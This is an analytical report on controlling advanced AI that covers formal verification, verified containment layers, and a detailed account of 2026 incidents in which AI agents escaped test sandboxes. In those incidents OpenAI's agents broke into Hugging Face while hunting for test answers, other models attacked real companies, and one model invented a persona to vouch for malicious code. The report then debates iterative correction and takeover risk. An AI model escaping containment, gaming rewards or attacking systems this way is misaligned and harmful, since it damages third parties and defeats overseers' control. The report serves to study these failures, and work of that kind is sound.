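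Another argument is that people cannot write morality down as a set of rules. A self-driving car may have to choose between its passengers and a group of pedestrians, and ethical theories differ on what it should do. This makes it very hard to define "harm" in general, but engineers don't need to settle any moral question to write a rule that a system may not open network connections.

Haider also uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. She imagines an AI that acts only when it can prove the results will be good, and that has to approve a more capable successor. It cannot simply trust the successor's reasoning. This could be a real problem if AI systems design their own replacements. But people could ask for a narrower proof, such as one that the successor never writes to files outside one folder, and a simple program could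 check it.

The most practically important argument is about incorrigibility, the tendency of a system to resist correction. Designers might try to make an AI indifferent to being shut down, but Haider cites work showing that such a system would not accept even a small loss to keep its off switch working, and might build successors without one. This is a weakness of particular designs and does not prove that every design must fail. Haider herself recommends monitoring, human oversight and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) to reduce the risk.

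### Programs that come with proofs

Other researchers have tried to make mathematics the basis of control. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They propose using AI to discover useful methods and write them as proof-carrying code, the programs with attached proofs described earlier. Chips and operating systems would run only such code. The AI could write everything except the proof checker. One checker they describe, for a large library of mathematics, is only 300 lines long.

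Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Researchers would instead extract what a network had learned and turn it into ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy case in which an automated tool did this for a network that had learned to add. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. Other skills may be much harder to extract. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that physicists can typically program a method they have discovered for steering a rocket, but not how they recognise their mothers.

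They also argue that only proof can guarantee control, because if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable AI may find that way. But engineers usually know only that nobody has found a proof. A proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof does not show that the system has a flaw.

### Where the proof meets the world

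A proof about code can show how the code will affect people only if it includes a description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it will not. The paper compares this approach to progress in bridge engineering. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

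The main objection is that the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. Suppose engineers prove that a hospital pump's program never delivers more than 10 millilitres of a drug per hour. The proof assumes that each turn of the motor delivers one millilitre. If a nurse fits a syringe twice as large, the patient gets twice the dose, even though the program does exactly what the engineers proved. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, people could rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

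The difficulty is greatest in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to produce a biological design only with a proof that it is safe for humans. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, calls such a proof wildly beyond the state of the art, since biologists do not even know what all of human DNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), also warns that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

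Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error each day, the minimum probability of safety over a year would be only about 69%. Raising it to 99% would require a daily chance of error of about one in 36,000. The calculation also needs a trustworthy value for ε, which is hard to get if a hostile AI system can look for situations where the model is wrong and steer towards them.

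To account for people's behavior, they suggest listing everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and requiring a proof that the plan is safe in every case. This is the same approach as the cautious filter and has the same drawback. If the list includes a nurse who ignores every alarm, few plans for running a hospital will pass.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read. They acknowledge that a model's accuracy may have to be traded off against people's ability to understand it. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that other people can challenge them.

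### What researchers have done since

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a programme in 2024, directed by Dalrymple, to test these ideas. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". It later cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

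The programme's current director, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the programme had moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Models of the wider world that agents can learn and people can formally check remain further off. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early results but still describes such models as a vision.

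A narrower approach avoids modelling either the world or the AI. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the layer of software that turns an agent's requests into actions. They assume the AI may make any request the software can express, and prove the layer will block every request that breaks the rules. They tested this on PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with four kinds of request. The rules let an agent read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the checking software checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

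The proof makes no assumptions about how the AI chooses its requests, so it holds however capable the AI is. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem does not rule out such a proof, because nobody has to predict what the AI will do. But the guarantee depends on a short and specific list of permitted actions, and would mean little if the list let the AI run any command. It also covers only actions that pass through the verified layer, so it does not protect against faults in the operating system or the hardware. It does not cover lies or persuasion either, so Alice could still receive a harmful design through a verified channel.

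Moon and Varshney also found that a proof can succeed because the specification is incomplete. In one version of their test, a language model left blank the part of the specification meant to describe the agent's actions. The safety rule then held trivially, because the specification contained no actions that could break it, and all the automatic checks accepted it. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the work of proving, people's trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools for auditing them. For the complaints agent described earlier, engineers could prove that no message leaves the company without the clerk's approval, but the proof would still hold if the clerk approved every message without reading it.

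## Have the environments used to test AI held?

Ordinary software sandboxes have not held reliably. During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into other organisations' computers while their developers or outside testers were training or testing them. In some cases, someone had left the sandbox connected to the internet by mistake. In others, OpenAI's agents got out of environments the company thought it had sealed. The agents reached the internet over a live connection, so none of these environments had an air gap. The cases are therefore evidence about what Babcock and colleagues call light containment, but provide little evidence about the stricter grades.

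### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case began while OpenAI was training several research models not meant for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to May 12, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone. On May 26, an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no access to it. A team at OpenAI saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled the later security incident did not know about the messages or understand their significance. An alert in June did not stop the testing either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

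On July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. Staff opened a security investigation the next day, removed access that the agents had gained, and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. By July 8 they had finished and cybersecurity tests had resumed. That same day, agents got back onto the internet and began exchanging messages again.

The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's timeline, they obtained working login details on July 10 and spread through Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and 12. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the whole attack to July 9–13, based on Hugging Face's records.

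Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken in, though it did not know whose. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison, reconstructs what followed. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19, OpenAI's own security monitoring flagged unusual activity. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had come across, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, ten weeks after the first message.

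The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They gained administrator or near-administrator rights across several groups of servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that the agents tampered with its public models or datasets. According to Forlini, the attack involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Agents also gained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's research computers, though OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

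This was serious but not a lasting takeover. The agents held administrator rights across much of an organisation for a few days, and Hugging Face removed them without having to shut down services that the public depends on. It would probably count as a deviation, the mildest of the three classes that Stix and colleagues propose.

### What the agents were after

The agents were looking for the answers to a test called ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and the test's designers suspected that a few might be impossible, Fortune (2026) reports. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents mentioned in their messages during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task looked for its solution elsewhere, and some attacked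 companies that might have it.

The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the correct answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading program to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this.

OpenAI found that its training had sometimes reinforced reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way to earn a higher score. An expert quoted by Scientific American argued that the model had "not gone rogue" because it was doing what its developers had asked, though by cheating. That is a fair description of the motive, but the agents still acted outside human direction, even without a goal of their own. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised before carrying on. Others read the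 messages and refused to take part.

### Repairs, and a second escape

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, and paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), though the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It built more isolated sandboxes and further restricted internet access. It also began requiring monitors to read its more capable models' written reasoning whenever those models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

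On September 20, an agent in training got out anyway and sent questions to a public chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and employees shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

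This escape did far less harm than the one in July, but it was the first that OpenAI had reported since its repairs. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

### Cases at other developers

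In April, before any of this became public, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that the company found out when a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from the model.

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which models entered the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs such tests, had left the internet available.

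In the worst of the three incidents, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software as part of the exercise, and it ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and notified the organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic found a fourth case in September.

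Irregular's tests also led to break-ins by models from other developers. On August 5, Meta said an error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, which the model used to break into another company's service, according to CTV News. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the company's internal systems. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google admitted in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Google said the model had done no damage and had stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

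A milder case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. On August 7, the American firm Frontier Security said the model had broken out of a British government testing environment (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). The model copied the test's answers from a public website but attacked nobody. The UK AI Security Institute, which had designed the environment, replied that the environment had not been set up properly for this test (每日经济新闻, *National Business Daily*, 2026).

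The institute had just had an incident of its own, in tests it ran from July 25 to 28. Across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. Its report, quoted by Willison (2026), says it gave the agents internet access deliberately, so no sandbox failed. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented a second person to vouch for it. These attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. The tests began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

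Agents with permission to use the web have also gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Kahn writes that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents besides the one involving Hugging Face, including cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and leaks of ChatGPT users' private images.

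There have probably been more cases than the known ones. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). Google had known about its three break-ins since July but did not disclose them until a newspaper asked. Victims may not notice an incident, so a developer that doesn't search its old test records may never learn that it has one to report.

### Bad walls, missing guards or clever prisoners?

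Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, blames the environments. She told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure, and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed because models inside it could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, where engineers often use air gaps. She said the standard of safety in a nuclear plant is very different from the one large technology companies use.

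An air gap around OpenAI's research computers would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Staff could have carried approved software across by hand, though this would have taken longer. But the agents could still have exchanged messages and taken over other machines on their own side of the gap, so OpenAI would have needed barriers there too.

Khlaaf's explanation fits the Irregular cases even better, because the models in those cases did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. Anthropic says that its models used only basic techniques against the three organisations, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. An open connection explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs after recognising that the system was real. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the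 real company must be part of the exercise.

Another explanation is that OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened. But people had seen warning signs as early as May, so better monitoring and a clear duty to act on warnings would very likely have limited the damage.

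The September escape shows how much depends on being able to stop an agent once it is detected. The monitor worked and a person responded within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent stayed online for two and a half hours. In July, by Willison's account, agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator rights across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Stopping them after two and a half hours might have prevented the worst of that, but a delay that long leaves little margin if later models work faster. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would require a way to shut such systems down.

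The most pessimistic explanation is that capable models will find a way out of whatever their developers build. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that the company always tried to patch the holes but it was impossible to patch everything "a creative AI can do". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if this one cannot be contained. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus expects more incidents and complains that developers treat such problems as an afterthought.

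OpenAI's record gives this view some support. Its agents regained internet access on the day staff finished the July repairs, and another agent escaped about a month after the company announced its August improvements. But two failed repairs don't show that every repair must fail. OpenAI rebuilt the service in July without understanding what the agents had been doing, and it attributed the September escape to a gap in its network restrictions, which is an ordinary mistake. Nobody has yet tested these models in an environment sealed to the standards of a nuclear plant and watched throughout, so we don't know whether they would escape from one.

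For now, weak containment and missing monitoring explain most of what happened. Developers know how to fix both, which is encouraging. Still, it is discouraging that some of the richest and most technically skilled companies in the world made elementary mistakes while testing whether their models were dangerous.

### Models without their usual safeguards

Several of the worst cases involved models without the protections that customers' versions have. Developers remove these for cybersecurity tests to measure everything a model can do. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had switched off the filters that normally block attacks, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise the computers around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI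 uses in ChatGPT.

These cases therefore overstate how often a commercial chatbot would do such things. They are a better guide to what could happen if someone stole a model or ran an open-weight one, since that person could leave out the safeguards. They are also a good guide to what happens inside laboratories, where developers run their newest models before anyone knows what protections those models need.

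### Are newer models better behaved?

Of the three Claude models in Anthropic's July review, only the newest stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real, and even it had broken into a company's application before it stopped. This is some evidence that newer models are more likely to stop, but the comparison is very weak, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it covers only three models in three different situations.

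Anthropic then recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software and found that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at "concerning rates".

Even a low rate of break-ins would matter, because developers run so many tests. Only about one in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's July review led to a break-in, but those break-ins affected three organisations.

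Anthropic is also cautious about applying the results of its recreation to the real world, because the recreation was itself a simulation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, but it may also behave worse. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have been more careful with real targets. But such care would not protect real targets that a model mistakes for simulated ones, and Claude made that mistake in most of the attacks in which it broke into companies earlier in the year.

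## Will repeated failure and correction be enough?

OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face break-in did not prevent another escape in September, but that escape did far less harm. Supporters of iterative correction would expect this, since engineers rarely fix a new technology at the first attempt. Critics agree that people learn from such failures, but doubt that they can learn enough before an irreversible one happens. Repeated correction will probably make AI systems much safer, but it cannot remove that danger unless engineers fix the systems faster than the systems become dangerous, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

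### How other machines became safe

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, often compared AI with the jet engine. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He added that airliners needed decades of fine tuning, and that no sensible company would have sent a thousand people across the Atlantic on an untested jet. TIME's editors added a note on the harm to people from aviation's trial and error.

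The Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, shows how engineers learned from repeated failure. One broke up in flight in January 1954. Its makers modified the other aircraft without knowing the cause, flights resumed in March, and a second Comet broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate thousands of flights, until the cabin split from metal fatigue. Designers of later airliners could allow for this fatigue.

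OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its own products. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap. People could practise for such a leap only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. The company now sees AI development as a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Releasing a model shows how people use and misuse it, and gives society time to adapt.

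Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the statement biases the company towards releasing a system unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Evidence that strong may exist only after the harm has happened.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, a robot might be told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

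They also argue that safety can be good for business. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Where the market doesn't reward safety, regulation can make companies bear the cost of their accidents, as it eventually did with steamboats, mines and early aviation.

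Society can adapt even when a technology takes it by surprise. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall the first internet worms, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine and did billions of dollars of damage. People responded with better software, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, though Kapoor and Narayanan admit the transition was neither smooth nor painless. Their earlier *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that institutions should react nimbly to effects they cannot foresee instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

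The best example from an AI laboratory is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had built a model that could work alone for very long periods, and gave a limited number of staff access to it. The model misbehaved in ways that none of the tests had caught. In one case it published results on a public website, although it had been told to report them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no further serious breach of the safeguards. Tests written in advance would not have done as well, because nobody had thought of these failures.

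### What a correction needs

A crash leads to safer aircraft only if people notice the failure, remain able to make repairs, and find and fix the cause before the next failure. If the technology keeps advancing, the lesson must also apply to later and more powerful versions.

Aviation does well on all of these, but none of them is guaranteed with AI. An airliner crash is hard to overlook. It kills the people on board but leaves the factories, the investigators and the rest of the fleet unharmed. Wreckage preserves evidence, and regulators can ground other aircraft while they study it. Metal fatigues for the same reasons in large and small aircraft, and its behavior doesn't change when an inspector is watching.

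### Repairs that hide the fault

People may not notice when an AI system fails. OpenAI's agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems before anyone at OpenAI knew. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June also became known only later, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

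A repair can also make the remaining failures harder to see. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on his or her screen. The programmers could fix the errors, but it is easier to stop the software from reporting them. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive thinks the software is steadily improving. Over time the product gets worse because the hidden errors are never fixed.

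Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, has the same flaw. People rate a model's behaviour, and the developer trains the model to get higher ratings. This removes some faults, but faults that the raters overlook don't lower the ratings, so training also favours faults of that kind. This can happen even if the model isn't clever and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

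Invented numbers for the complaints agent from earlier in the report can show how this happens. Suppose the agent sends 10,000 replies a month, 100 of them falsely promise a refund, and the clerk catches 80 of those. The developer trains the agent to avoid whatever the clerk flagged, and the next month the clerk catches only five. The agent may now make six false promises, nearly all of which the clerk catches, or it may make 60, most of them worded so well that the clerk believes them. Training penalised only the false promises that the clerk recognised, so it could have produced either result, and the clerk would count five in both cases.

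The company could check a sample of replies about refunds against its payment records, which don't depend on how convincing a reply sounds. To know whether a repair has worked, a developer needs a measure like this, one that training could not have improved just by changing appearances. Such a measure is easy to find for refunds, but there is no comparable record of what a system would do if it had far more power.

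OpenAI's work on its long-running model partly meets this standard. The company replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. It also found that models that did better on tests built from real incidents behaved more safely in real use, which is stronger evidence than the test scores alone. But OpenAI could count only detected misbehaviour.

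Other faults stay hidden because people don't know what to look for. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm took decades of large-scale use to show, so no short laboratory trial would have revealed it. He also imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The generator works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether it can be turned into a bomb. He grants that observation can draw attention to a neglected problem, but only if the problem appears during testing.

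Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity is still here. He replies that humanity survived only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. If so, hidden faults matter most when a system becomes powerful enough that its first visible failure could wipe out humanity before anyone could correct it.

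### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's central argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is that a misaligned system beyond some level of ability would kill everyone, leaving nobody to improve the design. He thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as scientists often do, and that most of the danger comes from having to get it right on the "first critical try".

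Yudkowsky's clearest illustration, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA put on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew that no one could go there to repair it, so they designed it to receive new software by radio. This worked until November 1982, when they sent an update to help with an ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, including one for this mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

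An AI system in a computer network could cause a similar failure on purpose by taking over the tools that staff would use to remove it. If this happened on one company's network, the failure would be critical only if the system could also reach the backups or spread faster than people could rebuild. A failure can be critical without killing anyone if it leaves people unable to correct it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of often conflating this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects them to learn a great deal by studying small models of the problem in the laboratory and testing which solutions work.

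*AGI Ruin* does say that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, and in the 2026 essay Yudkowsky complains that critics keep attacking a position he doesn't hold. In the discussion below *Irretrievability* on the website LessWrong, several commenters concluded that both sides believe in learning from weaker systems but disagree about whether it will be enough. One pointed out that this is a question of quantity, which the essay doesn't settle. That seems right, because the spacecraft examples show that careful engineers can fail at a first attempt, but not how often AI developers would.

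Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) adds that critical tries are common and usually harmless. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned, and could not learn from being wrong. People don't usually worry about this because poisoning is so unlikely. Having only one attempt is frightening when failure is also reasonably likely, so an argument based on having only one attempt also needs evidence that alignment is hard.

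Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen. He ties it to the first time that AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they could disempower all of humanity if they tried. People are safe until then because the systems are too weak, but after that their safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He thinks people can work to prevent any single AI from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong in comparison.

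But the rest of the world may need other AI systems to stay strong. If only an AI can guard a network against a superintelligent hacker, the guards and the hacker could together have an advantage that none of them has alone. People could try to stop them from coordinating, for instance by monitoring their communication channels. This might work for systems somewhat more capable than people, but Carlsmith doubts it would work for much more capable ones.

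AI systems could also overwhelm people without coordinating. Carlsmith describes one agent that escapes and copies itself onto servers in one country, and another that later does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, so iterative correction could prevent a disaster. If they are days apart, perhaps because a war has given many systems an opportunity at once, correction would come too late and people may not recover.

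One commenter on LessWrong applied Yudkowsky's argument to the AI, suggesting that a system that tries to take over also gets only one attempt and so should expect to fail. This is a good reason to doubt that takeover would be easy. But the two sides' positions are not equal, because people would have to win every time if developers kept building new systems. Another commenter doubted that defeating one AI would lead people to prevent later attempts permanently.

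### Finding the cause in time

The Comet's makers learned that modifying an aircraft without knowing why it had failed doesn't make it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a car or an aeroplane fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

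A break-in by an AI agent looks more like the transport case, since servers keep records of what happened. Explaining why the agent did it is harder, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that researchers can only partly interpret. The agent's written reasoning helps, as it did when OpenAI established that its agents had been hunting for test answers. But for many systems, investigators can at best offer a plausible story about how training led to the behaviour.

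Even when the physics is well understood, the cause of a failure is not always certain. NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, after 11 months of flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. There was no wreckage to examine, and the best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky points out that NASA understood the relevant physics and chemistry thoroughly, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well.

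Correcting failures depends on speed as much as understanding. France spent years before the Second World War building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts on its borders. It expected a German attack through the Ardennes forest to be slow enough for French troops to respond, but the Germans got through faster. Yudkowsky uses this example to answer people who find gradual AI progress reassuring. The invasion was also gradual, since one battalion crossed the border after another, but France could not redesign its defences between battalions.

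A commenter on *Irretrievability* described these cases in engineering terms. A controller keeps a system on course only if it can correct errors faster than they grow. With Viking 1, engineers lost the ability to correct anything. With Mars Observer, the error grew for months and no instrument detected it. France expected the enemy to move more slowly, and its own forces to respond faster, than they did. On this account, it matters little in itself whether AI progress is smooth or sudden. People need to repair each fault before the next version makes it more dangerous, and slowing development is one way to give them time.

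*The Problem* argues that this time will be short, because systems as capable as people are likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. Christiano also expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones, possibly a few years and conceivably months. But he thinks AI systems will speed up both alignment and capabilities research, so people could learn faster during that period than they do now.

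### Do the lessons carry over?

Even if people survive a failure in a weak system, find the cause and repair it in time, the repair must still work on a much stronger system. Yudkowsky gives two reasons in *AGI Ruin* for thinking it may not. Some faults, such as deceiving developers, appear only when a system becomes capable enough. Others disappear after a first patch but return later because a more capable system has options that the patch did not cover.

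People also cannot safely test a superintelligence by giving it real power and seeing whether it abuses it. They have to extrapolate from systems too weak to take over. Yudkowsky compares this with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The small loan is a poor test because a thief who hoped to get the billion later would repay it too.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that systems must prove themselves on small tasks before being given larger ones. A serious problem for this argument is that a system that understood theft was wrong, but was waiting for a better opportunity, would pass such a test, unlike their paperclip robot, which is too literal to understand that theft is wrong. They call deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI systems to catch it. Those hopes are reasonable,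 but they rely on detection methods that testing systems on small tasks first does not itself provide.

Extrapolation can go wrong without any deception. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, America's first full-scale test of a thermonuclear bomb, in 1954. Its designers, some of the best physicists in the world, expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

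Carlsmith's counterexample is the moon landing, which succeeded at the first attempt. He writes that people sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. So the critics' argument depends on the claim that no safe practice is similar enough to handling a superintelligence. That is plausible for a system that behaves differently when it knows it cannot win, but less plausible for monitoring and emergency shutdowns, which staff can practise with any system that is able to cause trouble.

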